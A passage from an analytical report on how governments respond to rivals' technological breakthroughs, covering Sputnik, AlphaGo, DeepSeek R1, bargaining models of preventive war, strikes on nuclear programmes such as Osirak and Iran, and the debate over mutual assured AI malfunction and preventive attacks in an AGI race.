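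Johnson's Senate hearings began on 25 November 1957. Edward Teller, the physicist who had campaigned for the hydrogen bomb, testified first. Time's *Unpleasant Information* reported his gloomy account of American strength. Less than two weeks later, a Vanguard rocket exploded on its launch pad in front of the world's press. When the hearings ended in January, 73 witnesses had given more than 1,300 pages of testimony, according to NASA's *The U.S. Response to Sputnik*.

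Johnson then pressed for more missiles. On 9 January he announced that three military experts had privately told the senators that production could and should go faster, The Harvard Crimson reported. A week later he told a closed session that Congress might have to take the initiative from the White House, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Senator's Evidence On U.S. Air "Initiative"*.

Eisenhower had already moved some way towards him. On 7 January he asked for $1.26 billion in new money for the current year and permission to transfer another $110 million, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Eisenhower Asks For Funds For Missiles*. More airfields and alert facilities for the bombers came first in the request, and were also the Gaither panel's most urgent concern. The table shows total missile spending, taken from Eisenhower's *Annual Budget Message to the Congress* (1958).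 The 1957 fiscal year ended in June, before Sputnik.

| Fiscal year | Missile spending ($ billions) | Change from previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 1955 | 1.9 | |
| 1956 | 1.7 | –0.2 |
| 1957 | 3.0 | +1.3 |
| 1958 (estimate) | 4.3 | +1.3 |
| 1959 (estimate) | 5.3 | +1.0 |

Spending grew as much in the year before Sputnik as in the year of the launch. The part spent on longer-range ballistic missiles had risen from $1 million in 1953 to $1 billion in 1957. The increases therefore began before Sputnik, though the launch may have sustained them. Eisenhower proposed to offset part of the increase by spending $1.5 billion less on aircraft and older weapons in 1959 than in 1957, and he still forecast a small surplus. His January plans provided for 130 intercontinental missiles by mid-1963, far fewer than the 600 the Gaither panel wanted, though the Pentagon was still studying whether to order more.

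The alarm had much more influence on the new institutions. On 7 February 1958 McElroy set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) inside the Pentagon, which he could do by directive, without waiting for Congress. The agency began with space technology, missile defence and the detection of nuclear tests, according to *DARPA*, a history of the agency. Defense Media Network's *DARPA's 60-Year Space Adventure* calls it the country's first real space agency, though the Army had already put the first American satellite into orbit.

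Eisenhower was at first unenthusiastic about a separate civilian space agency, but he came to accept the idea and signed the act creating NASA in July 1958. The agency opened on 1 October. Johnson had begun the hearings thinking of space mainly as a battlefield, but the witnesses persuaded him that it also had scientific and commercial uses.

Of the responses to Sputnik, the National Defense Education Act had the least to do with satellites. The Senate had passed bills for federal education funding in each of the three previous Congresses, and all had failed in the House. According to a Senate history that STS Infrastructures quotes, on the day Sputnik was launched, committee clerk Stewart McClure suggested to his chairman, Lister Hill, that they might get such a bill passed by calling it a defence bill. Hill and his co-author in the House, Carl Elliott, gave the bill the new name. Elliott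 had gone to Congress in the 1940s hoping to create scholarships, as his former assistant recalls in WHYY's *Why Sputnik's signal still reverberates in U.S. classrooms*.

Even so, the bill's supporters nearly ran out of time. By the summer of 1958 demand for better education had faded to "a whisper on Capitol Hill", and Time's *Dead Calm for Federal Aid* described both versions of the bill as stuck in committee. The House version would have cost about $1 billion over seven years. Eisenhower signed the act on 2 September. The U.S. Congress's *National Defense Education Act of 1958* (1958) authorised, among other things, 5,500 graduate fellowships over four years.

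Congress also reorganised the Pentagon that August, giving the secretary of defense more direct control over the fighting forces and weapons research. The Gaither panel had recommended such changes, arguing that new weapons no longer fitted the old divisions between the services. *The History of the Office of the Secretary of Defense, 1947–1961* notes that Robert McNamara, who took over the Pentagon in 1961, used the reorganisation act as the basis for much larger reforms.

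### Overreaction or useful investment

The measures that best addressed the military problem were among the least visible. Bombers that can take off within minutes are harder to destroy on the ground, whether the attacker has four missiles or 400, so the United States needed them even if the intelligence estimates were wrong. Early-warning radar and clearer lines of command were useful for the same reason. The case for 600 intercontinental missiles was much weaker because it depended on matching a Soviet force that turned out to be tiny.

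The United States created NASA mostly in response to public alarm. The Soviet satellite posed no military threat, and a civilian agency would have been a poor response if it had. But lost prestige was a real problem. NSC 5520 had identified this risk in advance, and the acting secretary of state told the National Security Council that even the best allies needed reassurance. ARPA's founders gave it some work that addressed the alarm and some that addressed Soviet military capability. The education act could not have affected the military balance for years, because its graduate fellows first had to finish their studies.

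People who think the country overreacted can point to the missile gap, the false belief that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles. The hearings helped spread this belief, which made it harder to argue for restraint. The strongest evidence for overreaction is that officials with better information were calmer. According to Luhrssen's review, Yanek Mieczkowski concludes in his history of the episode that Eisenhower's response was right in the long term but politically short-sighted.

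The contrary view is that alarm allowed the government to do things it should have done already. American Heritage argues that both Truman and Eisenhower had missed the potential of satellites for spying and for displaying strength, and that the public then insisted on an energetic space programme. The education act is the better example, because its supporters had tried before and failed. It also shows that such investment depends on earlier preparation, since Hill and Elliott had legislation ready before the alarm and it still took eleven months.

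Eisenhower's refusals matter to both arguments. The country avoided the most expensive proposal of the period because he let public pressure expand missile and science programmes and create new agencies, but not build shelters. If he had endorsed the whole Gaither programme in November 1957, the case that the country overreacted would be much stronger.

### AlphaGo and China's plan of 2017

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the British-based company Google DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, the Chinese world champion, in China. Kania (2017), in *AlphaGo and Beyond*, describes how the first match led the Chinese armed forces, which had usually learned from other countries' wars, to hold high-level seminars on what AlphaGo's win meant for war.

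Officers were most interested in what AlphaGo meant for command. Go has too many possible positions for a computer to check them all, so AlphaGo had to estimate which moves were promising, and some strategists thought a similar system could help plan battles. Some expected fighting to become so fast that human decisions would slow an army down. Go was limited evidence for these conclusions, because its rules are fixed and both players can see the whole board.

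The public played a much smaller part in China's response to AlphaGo than in the American response to Sputnik in 1957. Censors banned live streaming of AlphaGo's 2017 match, perhaps because Google's services were blocked in China. Chinese leaders also had no opposition party holding hearings, and military planners could draw lessons from AlphaGo without having to reassure voters.

In July 2017 the Chinese government published a national plan to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. The timing is weak evidence that the plan was a response to AlphaGo. Kania reports that by the time AlphaGo defeated Ke Jie, China had already issued several national technology plans that covered AI and set up a national laboratory for deep learning, the method behind AlphaGo. In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, Singer and Sheehan (2025) explain the plan mainly through economic policy, as the government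 wanted new sources of growth and had done well with state support for 5G mobile networks.

Most of what China's 2017 AI plan mobilised already existed. The state had been building up its own venture capital funds since 2005, and the plan directed them towards AI. China's share of worldwide investment in AI start-ups rose from 11 per cent in 2016 to 48 per cent in 2017, too large a change to credit to a plan that appeared midway through that year. AlphaGo probably made senior officers take military AI more seriously, and it may have helped the plan's supporters.

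ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in November 2022, had a clearer effect on Chinese policy. It showed that American companies were ahead at a time when China's economy was slowing badly. In April 2023 Chinese regulators proposed to hold AI companies responsible for the truth and accuracy of everything their models produced, a requirement that was impossible to meet in practice. Scholars and companies objected, and the regulators softened the rules by July. Singer and Sheehan attribute the change to both the American lead and the slowing economy, but it is impossible to tell from their account which mattered more.

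### DeepSeek's R1

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem in steps before it answers. A week later, alarmed investors began a sell-off among major AI companies that exceeded $1 trillion. Defense One's *To China, DeepSeek is more than an app* reported that President Trump called the release a "wakeup call". Like Sputnik, R1 was a shock because of who had built it. Langan Riekhof and Lin write that American policymakers had assumed China could not produce globally competitive AI at scale.

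Researchers had less reason to be surprised. DeepSeek had released another impressive model in December, and researchers could download R1 and test it. They could also see that DeepSeek had depended on American chips, mainly a version that Nvidia had designed to comply with export rules. DeepSeek's founder acknowledged that the shortage of better chips constrained the company. Chinese commentators, however, presented R1 as proof that American export controls had failed.

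The measures most often linked to R1 fall into two groups. Some were under way before the markets fell:

- The United States had restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022.
- In the week before R1's release, the outgoing Biden administration published a wider rule limiting chip exports to most of the world.
- OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres, on 21 January.
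- President Trump ordered officials to write an AI action plan on 23 January.

Other measures were direct reactions to DeepSeek. Texas banned its app from state government devices on 31 January, and members of Congress introduced a similar bill for federal devices in February. American and Singaporean authorities investigated whether restricted chips had reached the company through Singapore. These narrow steps dealt with data security and export-control enforcement, and did little to change how fast the United States or China could develop AI.

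R1's effect on chip policy is harder to establish. In April 2025 the US government began to require licences for the H20, a chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. R1 had strengthened the argument for this, since a company that could do so much with limited chips might do more with a steady supply. But any tightening that R1 prompted lasted only a few months. In May the administration withdrew the broader Biden rule on chip exports, in July it agreed to let H20 sales resume, and in December Trump said he would allow exports of the more powerful H200.

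The shock over DeepSeek's R1 has had a longer-lasting effect on intelligence and testing. The July 2025 action plan directed the government's AI testing centre to evaluate Chinese models, and the centre published its first study of DeepSeek that September. It was still testing new Chinese models in 2026. Within days of the sell-off, OpenAI complained that DeepSeek might have used distillation. When US agencies accused six Chinese companies of the practice in September 2026, they had many more models than R1 to consider. The shock can therefore explain why officials started looking at distillation, but not what they concluded twenty months later.

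DeepSeek's R1 raised confidence in Beijing without changing the strategy much. When the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, held a study session on AI in April 2025, several specialists in DigiChina's *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI* were surprised by how little had changed. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, saw no strategic adjustment after DeepSeek's success, and Helen Toner of Georgetown University found the language consistent with earlier party statements. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society put more weight on Xi Jinping's call to master advanced chips, which he read as a direct response to American controls.

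Local governments and state-owned companies rushed to adopt DeepSeek's models, but venture capital for Chinese AI start-ups fell by almost half in the first quarter of 2025 compared with a year earlier. The authorities also began to guard DeepSeek as a national asset. According to Singer and Sheehan, provincial officials reportedly screened its potential investors and told recruiters to leave its staff alone, and some employees handed in their passports.

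## Stopping the rival by attack or sabotage

A government that learns of a rival's breakthrough can try to stop it instead of catching up. It could use covert sabotage, a single air raid or full-scale war. War harms both sides, so they ought to be able to find a deal that leaves each better off than fighting would. Political scientists have tried to explain why they sometimes cannot.

### Why a deal can fail

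Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) starts from the fact that war destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so there must be some peaceful division that both would prefer. They may fail to reach it because each hides how strong it is, or because a state that is growing stronger cannot commit itself to keeping today's bargain. The second problem is the one that leads to preventive war.

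A rising state can promise never to use its new strength to demand more, but no court can enforce that promise. After the breakthrough, the rising state would gain by demanding a larger share, and the declining state would have to agree because it would do worse in a war. The declining state can foresee this, so it may fight while it still has a good chance of winning, even if each side understands the other perfectly.

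On this account, the declining state fears the peace it would have to accept later, not a later attack. Fearon's example is Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990. If Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have had great bargaining power over the United States, which relied on oil.

Fearon also applies the idea to 1914. German leaders were willing to risk a European war partly because Russia's army was growing. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but nobody would have believed the promise, since a stronger Russia could push harder there at little risk. Fear of a stronger Russia made German leaders more willing to gamble, but Fearon doubts that it caused the war by itself, because they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

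In his model, the one way for the rising state to avoid attack is to give away or limit some of the sources of its new strength, which it may choose to do. European powers used to do something similar when a state that gained territory let its neighbours gain some too. A state with a new technology could share it, though that is much harder to arrange once the technology works and its owner has begun to benefit.

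### How sure a government would have to be

A simplified version of Fearon's model shows when an attack pays. Two states divide a prize worth 1 in every period. The declining state knows or guesses five things:

- **p** is its chance of winning a war now.
- **p'** is its chance of winning after the rival's breakthrough.
- **c** is what a war would cost it in each period, measured against the prize.
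- **d** is how much it values a gain next period compared with the same gain now.
- **q** is the probability that the breakthrough is real.

If it attacks, the winner keeps the whole prize for good. On average the declining state gets p in each period and pays c. Later periods count for less, and the sum 1 + d + d² + … equals 1/(1 − d), so:

value of attacking = (p − c) ÷ (1 − d)

If it waits, the best it can hope for in this period is that the rival hands over the whole prize. From the next period on, the rival concedes only the minimum needed to prevent a war. That minimum is p' − c if the breakthrough is real and p − c if it is not, so:

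value of waiting = 1 + [d ÷ (1 − d)] × [q(p' − c) + (1 − q)(p − c)]

Subtracting one from the other and multiplying by 1 − d shows that attack pays when:

d × q × (p − p') > (1 − d) × (1 − p + c)

The left side is the future loss that the attack prevents, weighted by the chance that the loss would have happened. The right side is what the declining state loses now by attacking, which is the cost of war plus the part of the prize it could have had peacefully. If q is 1, the inequality is Fearon's condition rearranged.

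Suppose d is 0.9, and the breakthrough would cut the declining state's chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.3. With a war cost of 0.1, attacking is worth 5.0. Waiting is worth 2.8 if the breakthrough is real and 5.5 if it is not. The state therefore does better to attack if it is more than about 19 per cent sure that the breakthrough is real.

| Cost of war per period | Value of attacking | Value of waiting, breakthrough real | Value of waiting, breakthrough not real | Confidence needed |
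|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.0 | 2.8 | 5.5 | 19% |
| 0.3 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 3.7 | 26% |
| 0.4 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.8 | 44% |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.9 | no level is enough |

The inequality applies only while c is no larger than p', here 0.3. Above that, the declining state would accept an offer of nothing rather than fight after the breakthrough, and the rival's offer cannot go any lower. Further increases in the cost of war therefore make attacking worse without making waiting any worse. At a cost of 0.5, even certainty does not justify an attack.

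The low figures in the last column are alarming. If a government attacked whenever it was 20 per cent sure that a rival had made a breakthrough, and its estimates were accurate, there would be no breakthrough in four out of five cases.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that the same mechanism lies behind several kinds of war and some domestic conflicts. Bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more in one period than the two sides would save by not fighting. In his version of preventive war, the declining state makes the offers, which is a better position than Fearon gives it, but it still attacks if the shift is large enough. When both states care almost as much about the future as about the present, the condition is simple:

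shift in the chance of winning × share of the prize that survives a war > share that the war destroys

A sudden shift of 0.3 makes war worthwhile if the war would destroy less than about 23 per cent of the prize. If the same shift came in ten equal steps, with time for a new bargain after each, war would have to destroy less than 3 per cent to be worthwhile. A slow breakthrough is therefore much less dangerous than a sudden one of the same size.

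### Strikes that fail, delays and hidden programmes

An attack in this model permanently prevents the breakthrough, but a real strike may miss its target or only delay the breakthrough. In the first row of the table, permanently preventing a real breakthrough spares the declining state a loss of 2.7, while attacking causes it a loss of 0.5. Delaying the breakthrough by two periods would spare it a loss of only about 0.51. If the strike still caused a loss of 0.5, the government would have to be about 97 per cent sure that the breakthrough was real to justify striking. If the strike had only a 50 per cent chance of achieving that delay, even certainty would not be enough.

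But a raid on one building may cost far less than a war. At a cost of 0.1, a raid that causes a two-period delay is worthwhile at about 20 per cent confidence. This may be why governments that would never start a major war over a rival's technology still consider bombing a reactor. However, the attacker cannot control how the target responds. A raid that was expected to stay limited can lead to the war that the attacker had ruled out, or make the target more determined to build the weapon.

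The model also leaves out what causes the shift in power. Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue in *Known Unknowns* that most large, rapid shifts come from a state's decision to invest in military strength. If the investment is fully visible, an opponent can deter it by threatening to attack before it takes effect, and neither side fights. If the state can hide the investment, it may try to finish the weapon before its opponent finds out. The opponent knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence.

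Kocher's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* describes the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 as a preventive war over a nuclear programme that did not exist. It also quotes an objection from the political scientist David Lake, who found no uncertainty in Washington because everyone in the administration was convinced that Iraq was developing nuclear weapons. If Lake is right, a rule requiring high confidence before an attack would not have stopped the invasion, though one requiring several independent kinds of evidence might have.

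### The record of attacks on nuclear programmes

Nuclear programmes provide most of the evidence on preventive strikes against technology. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 when a state targeted the nuclear facilities or materials of a country without nuclear weapons. Many took place during wars. British commandos and Allied bombers attacked a heavy water plant in German-occupied Norway between 1942 and 1944, Iran and Iraq attacked each other's reactors in the 1980s, and the United States bombed Iraqi sites in 1991. Peacetime attacks are much rarer. By Fuhrmann's count, Israel had carried out two "bolt from the blue" raids, in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007.

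Several governments came close to attacking a rival's nuclear program but stopped. Indian Prime Minister Indira Gandhi approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s, then called it off at the last minute. In the 1970s, the Soviet Union asked the United States to help it attack a South African plant, but American officials were not interested. During the North Korean crisis of 1994, US Secretary of Defense William Perry was prepared to risk a war, but a diplomatic agreement ended the crisis for a time.

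Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, put the cases from 1941 to 2000 into a statistical analysis. They included attacks that governments seriously considered as well as those they carried out. Three things made an attack, or serious thought of one, more likely:

- the two states had fought each other before
- the state building the weapon was highly autocratic
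- the two states had different foreign policy interests

In 2020, Fox and colleagues reran the analysis with the original data and code and got the same estimate for previous violent conflict as Fuhrmann and Kreps. This confirms the calculation, but not the choice of cases or the explanation.

Fuhrmann and Kreps also found that fear of retaliation did not deter states and that fear of international condemnation did not seem to influence them. Individual cases seem to conflict with these findings. According to Fuhrmann's own survey, American officials did not attack Chinese and North Korean sites partly because they thought the military consequences too serious. Indian officials worried about being condemned if they attacked Kahuta. President George W. Bush turned down an Israeli request to bomb the Syrian reactor because he expected "severe blowback", although he was sure the air force could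 destroy it.

Both findings could be right if the downsides of an attack matter mostly when leaders decide whether to carry it out. A government that feels threatened may plan an attack regardless of the downsides, then drop the plan when the president or prime minister has to give the order. An analysis that groups planned attacks with actual ones would tend to miss this. The finding that autocracies are more often targets also needs careful interpretation, because many of the democracies that wanted nuclear weapons were friendly with the states best able to bomb them.

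Rachel Whitlark argues in *All Options on the Table* (2021) that the leaders who decide whether to attack bring settled beliefs into office about how dangerous the spread of nuclear weapons is and whether a particular enemy could be deterred once it had them. Leaders of the same country can therefore respond differently to the same programme, as John Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson did to China's.

In the model, each leader makes his own estimate of p', the state's prospects after the breakthrough. Intelligence agencies can do little to settle that estimate because it depends on how the rival will behave in the future. The statistics are more useful for identifying which pairs of states are at risk, while Whitlark's theory better explains why a state attacks under one leader and not the next.

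### The dispute over Osirak

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed the Osirak reactor near Baghdad. France had supplied it for peaceful purposes, and it was subject to international inspection. Iranian planes had attacked it the previous autumn but did little damage. The Israeli raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, said that if Israel had stood by, Saddam Hussein would have built several bombs and the country would have been lost.

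The raid clearly succeeded as a military operation. The argument that it also worked as policy is that Iraq lost its most important nuclear facility and still had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait nine years later.

Several scholars dispute this. Dan Reiter argues in a 2005 article, cited in Kreps and Fuhrmann's *Attacking the Atom*, that the Osirak reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons, and that French technicians and international inspectors would have made cheating difficult. Richard Betts goes further in "The Osirak Fallacy" (2006). He finds no evidence that the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb and thinks it may have sped one up.

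Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's "Revisiting Osirak" (2011) draws on Iraqi sources and reaches a more mixed conclusion. Before the raid, Iraq had been drifting towards a weapons option without a firm programme. Afterwards Saddam ordered a secret weapons programme based on uranium enrichment, a slower and more difficult route. It was badly run, but by 1991 Iraq was close to being able to build a weapon.

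If this is right, the raid gained time but made the eventual threat worse. It also made the programme harder to detect. When the United States bombed Iraq's nuclear sites in 1991, it missed some because American planners did not know they existed or where they were. Iraq's defeat in that war and the inspections that followed stopped the programme, but Israel could not have counted on either in 1981.

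Syria is a better example for supporters of such raids. It did not rebuild the reactor that Israel bombed in 2007, and few governments complained. In both countries, though, the attacker had to destroy only one important facility, and neither was about to finish a weapon.

### The strikes on Iran

Iran had several nuclear facilities, some deep underground. Israel began bombing the country on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June, attacking the sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan.

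In March of that year Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, had told Congress that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its supreme leader had not reauthorised the programme he suspended in 2003. When reporters reminded President Trump of this in June, he answered, "I don't care what she said." He thought Iran was very close to having a weapon.

The two statements partly addressed different questions. Gabbard was describing what Iran had decided to do, while Trump was talking about how quickly it could build a nuclear weapon. He could point to her own testimony that Iran's stock of enriched uranium was unprecedented for a country without nuclear weapons. By June international inspectors put the stock at about 440 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent, enough for around ten weapons if enriched further.

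A president who believes a rival must never be able to build a bomb at short notice can attack while accepting an estimate that the rival has not decided to build one. The public heard a dispute over intelligence, but much of the disagreement was about whether the ability to build a bomb quickly justified war or only the decision to build one, a question that a doctrine could have settled in advance.

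Officials then disagreed about the damage. In an early assessment that leaked within days, the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency judged that the strikes had set Iran back by only a few months. CIA director John Ratcliffe said Iran would need years to rebuild several key facilities. In early July, a Pentagon spokesman estimated the delay at one to two years. Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, thought Iran could be enriching some uranium again within months.

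These estimates are less contradictory than they look, because rebuilding an entire industry takes far longer than setting up a few centrifuges in a new place. How soon Iran could build a bomb depended heavily on whether it still had its enriched uranium. Inspectors could no longer check, because Iran had suspended cooperation with them in July. The attack had therefore damaged both the programme and the best source of information about it. As one would expect from Debs and Monteiro's argument, both attackers now had more reason to fear a hidden effort but were less able to confirm one.

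The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, in a much larger campaign that went well beyond nuclear sites. Nobody can now find out how quickly Iran would have recovered from the strikes of June 2025. The second campaign suggests that neither government thought the first strikes had solved the problem. If a strike can delay a rival's program by only one or two years at most, a government that chooses this policy has to be ready to strike again.

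### Mutual assured AI malfunction

The best-known proposal to use such threats against AI projects comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's AI chief. The paper is about superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A rival could dominate everyone else if it controlled a superintelligence, or endanger them if it lost control. *Superintelligence Strategy* concludes that any great power would sabotage another's project before it was finished, by methods ranging from covert interference with training to physical attacks on data centres.

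"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a situation in which any state that seeks an AI monopoly can expect its rivals to sabotage its projects. It calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. The paper partly predicts that states will behave this way and partly advises them to make the threat clear, so that no government tries for a monopoly and nobody has to carry out the sabotage.

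This is very close to Debs and Monteiro's peaceful case, in which a visible investment meets a credible threat and the investor gives up. For it to work, a government has to be able to see how far its rival has got, do enough damage to matter, and convince the rival that it would really act. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts all of this. A strategist at RAND, he restates objections that he and two colleagues had made earlier:

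- Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.
- Intelligence on a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war.
- Progress has no obvious threshold at which to attack.
- A state that reached superintelligence before the attack came could then prevent it.

Mazarr also thinks the comparison with the Cold War is backwards. Nuclear peace depended on each side knowing that it could not disarm the other, because enough weapons would survive to retaliate. Under MAIM, each side would depend on being able to strike first, and would study the other's laboratories with near-paranoid intensity. He would rather both governments promised not to attack and made their own systems harder to destroy.

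His objection about the number of targets applies mainly to bombing. Covert sabotage would need fewer resources and would be less likely to start a war. But it may fail to deter, because a company whose training run fails may blame its own engineers. To make the rival understand what happened, the saboteur has to reveal itself, and it then loses much of the protection of secrecy. Rendall and colleagues raise a related danger, that a state's leaders might enter a confrontation overestimating their strength because they don't know that cyberattacks have already compromised their systems.

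Even a successful physical attack might not gain much time. Suppose a country's computing capacity for AI doubles every year, and an attack destroys 90 per cent of it. If the suppliers are still working, they will deliver as much new capacity in the next year as the country had before the attack, which would put it back above its old level within about a year. Its researchers would also still have their knowledge. The government might shorten the delay further by giving the surviving computers to its leading company. A longer delay would require repeated attacks or attacks on the supply of chips, both of which look much more like war.

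It is less clear whether governments could see enough of a rival's work. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, predicts that China will follow American AI development closely and says American projects are probably not secure enough to prevent this. If so, the United States would be more visible than China and easier to deter. The paper adds that influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. Chinese leaders might therefore know what an American laboratory was doing and see no reason to stop it.

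Mazarr's most important disagreement with Hendrycks and colleagues is about speed. He expects superintelligence to arrive in a thousand small steps, unevenly across fields, and to take years to produce much military advantage. Powell's condition supports him, since slow shifts in power leave time for new bargains. But if AI systems greatly speed up AI research, the steps could come faster than diplomats can respond, and the danger of attack would return. Mazarr concedes that a single, profound threshold would change his conclusion.

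Another RAND author, Root (2026), reaches a pessimistic result in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, which models the race between the United States and China as a game. When the two play only once, they end up sabotaging each other. A one-round game is a poor model of two governments that deal with each other every week and can punish sabotage later, but it may fairly describe what leaders would do if they came to believe that the first state to finish would win for good.

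### Preventing a monopoly or preserving one

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) examines three scenarios and concludes that a state is more likely to go to war to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one, although the probability of war is low in absolute terms. People usually imagine the reverse, with the state that is behind attacking the one that is ahead. The revised version that RAND published, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps this conclusion but refers to preventive attacks, a wider category than war.

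Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, reports in his newsletter *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025) that the study identifies four variables leaders would consider: how power is likely to shift, how well an attack would work, what it would cost, and whether conflict with the rival is coming anyway. The first and third are already in the inequality above, as p − p' and c. The second is the allowance for failure and delay that the inequality lacks. The fourth concerns the model's assumption that the rival will use its new strength to concede as little as possible, which is plausible for a bitter enemy but much less so for a friendly state.

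The model also suggests one reason for the finding about monopolies. Suppose a state with AGI would win a war nine times out of ten, but only five times out of ten once its rival had AGI too. With d at 0.9 and a war cost of 0.1, it would need to be only about 6 per cent sure that the rival was about to succeed to justify attacking. A state without AGI might expect the same 0.4 drop in its chance of winning, from five in ten to one in ten, but it would need to be about 17 per cent sure because it has more to lose by fighting now. The state with AGI would also know from experience that the technology works, which the other state could only guess.

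Nuclear weapons are the main reason to expect neither attack. With these numbers, even the stronger state gains nothing from war once its losses reach 0.8, and its losses in a nuclear exchange would exceed the value of the whole prize. History gives only limited guidance, because states carried out almost all their strikes against countries without nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union seriously considered bombing Chinese nuclear facilities in 1969, after China had the bomb, but did not. Iraq did fire missiles at Israel's Dimona reactor in 1991, but missed by a long way.

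Others are more worried. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to the period just before one state develops superintelligence and finds a significant risk of war. Part of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about the technology. Burdette and Demelash also think the danger is greatest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth, decisive military advantages and a lasting lead for whoever gets it first.

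According to Clark, government advisers who convince leaders that AGI will be immensely powerful may make a preventive attack more likely, but if they say little, leaders will be unprepared. The study itself advises making an attack less worthwhile by spreading data centres out, protecting them and building spares, so that progress does not depend on a few vulnerable sites. This works whatever leaders believe about AGI, though it also makes a dangerous project harder to stop.

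CNAS recommends that the United States explore the same choice in a scenario exercise, testing when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. The case of Iran would help in designing the exercise. Players should have to decide whether they are acting on what China can do or on what it has decided to do, say how long a delay would justify the risk, and then play through the following year with much poorer intelligence than they had at the start.

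## Matching, offsetting or riding out the advance

A government that leaves a rival's programme alone can match the advance, offset it or ride it out. Matching means building the same thing, as the Soviet Union did with the atomic bomb and the United States did with the hydrogen bomb, which it expected the Soviets to build too. Offsetting means cancelling the technology's value by other, usually cheaper, means. Riding out the advance means becoming able to absorb whatever the rival does with the technology.

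| Response | What the government needs to know | How long it takes | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | How the technology works, and whether it is worth having | Usually years, but less if spies or publications supply the design | It comes too late, or copies something of little use |
| Offsetting | Where the technology is weak, and what the rival will turn it into | Often less than matching, but work has to start before the rival deploys | The rival fixes the weakness, or the threat never comes and the countermeasure stays |
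| Riding out | What has to survive, and for how long | Years of preparation beforehand | The damage is too great or lasts too long |

### Matching

Matching is attractive because the rival has already proved that the technology can work, but a government that copies it relies on the rival's judgement that it is worth having. In the 1970s Soviet analysts studied the American space shuttle and could not see how it would pay for itself, so they suspected a hidden military purpose. The Soviet government ordered its own shuttle, Buran, partly in case it turned out to need one. Buran flew once, without a crew, in 1988. The analysts had been right about the economics, since the American shuttle never became cheap to fly.

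States can also match a rival's weapons out of habit. In 1984 the United States twice tested a rocket that a fighter plane could fire at satellites. Two weeks after the second test, the Soviet government approved a similar weapon called Kontakt. Podvig reports in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* that the Soviet defence industry relied on an argument that had worked before, that it had to develop systems like the American ones. Kontakt's interceptor never reached flight tests.

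### How the United States answered Soviet missile defences

In the early 1960s the Soviet Union began building a missile defence system around Moscow. Radars would track incoming warheads and guide interceptor rockets towards them, and each interceptor would destroy its target with a nuclear explosion above the atmosphere. Nikita Khrushchev told American newspaper editors in 1962 that his country could hit a fly in outer space. By about 1970 the system had 64 launchers.

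Even if all 64 interceptors worked, they could stop only 64 warheads. An attacker with one warhead on each missile would need 65 missiles to be sure of getting one through. With three warheads per missile it would need 22, and with ten, seven. The United States had about 1,700 long-range missiles by 1967, so the Moscow system alone posed little threat to its ability to retaliate.

American satellites had also photographed a chain of new sites in the north-west of the Soviet Union, near Tallinn in Estonia, under the path that many American missiles would take. The CIA came to think the sites were for shooting down aircraft, because their radars looked too small to guide a missile defence. Air Force intelligence and some other military analysts thought the sites might also stop missiles, or that the Soviets might upgrade them to do so, which would mean the Soviet Union was building a missile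 defence for much of the country. The Tallinn line turned out to be an anti-aircraft system, the SA-5. It was probably designed to counter the B-70, a fast, high-flying bomber that the United States had already decided not to deploy.

Robert McNamara's Pentagon planned for a "greater-than-expected threat", testing its forces against Soviet programmes at or above the top of the range in the intelligence estimates. New missiles took years to build, and McNamara thought it much worse to have too few warheads than too many.

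A simplified calculation shows how much this mattered. McNamara's staff estimated that 400 one-megaton warheads would kill about 30 per cent of the Soviet population and destroy three-quarters of its industry. Suppose half of the 1,700 American missiles survive a Soviet first strike, with one warhead each. If the Moscow system works perfectly, it stops 64 warheads and nearly 800 get through. Now suppose the Soviet threat is greater than expected, so that only a quarter of the missiles survive and a nationwide defence can stop 1,000 warheads. With one warhead per missile, none get through. With four, about 700 get through, and although these warheads would be smaller, the damage would still be enormous.

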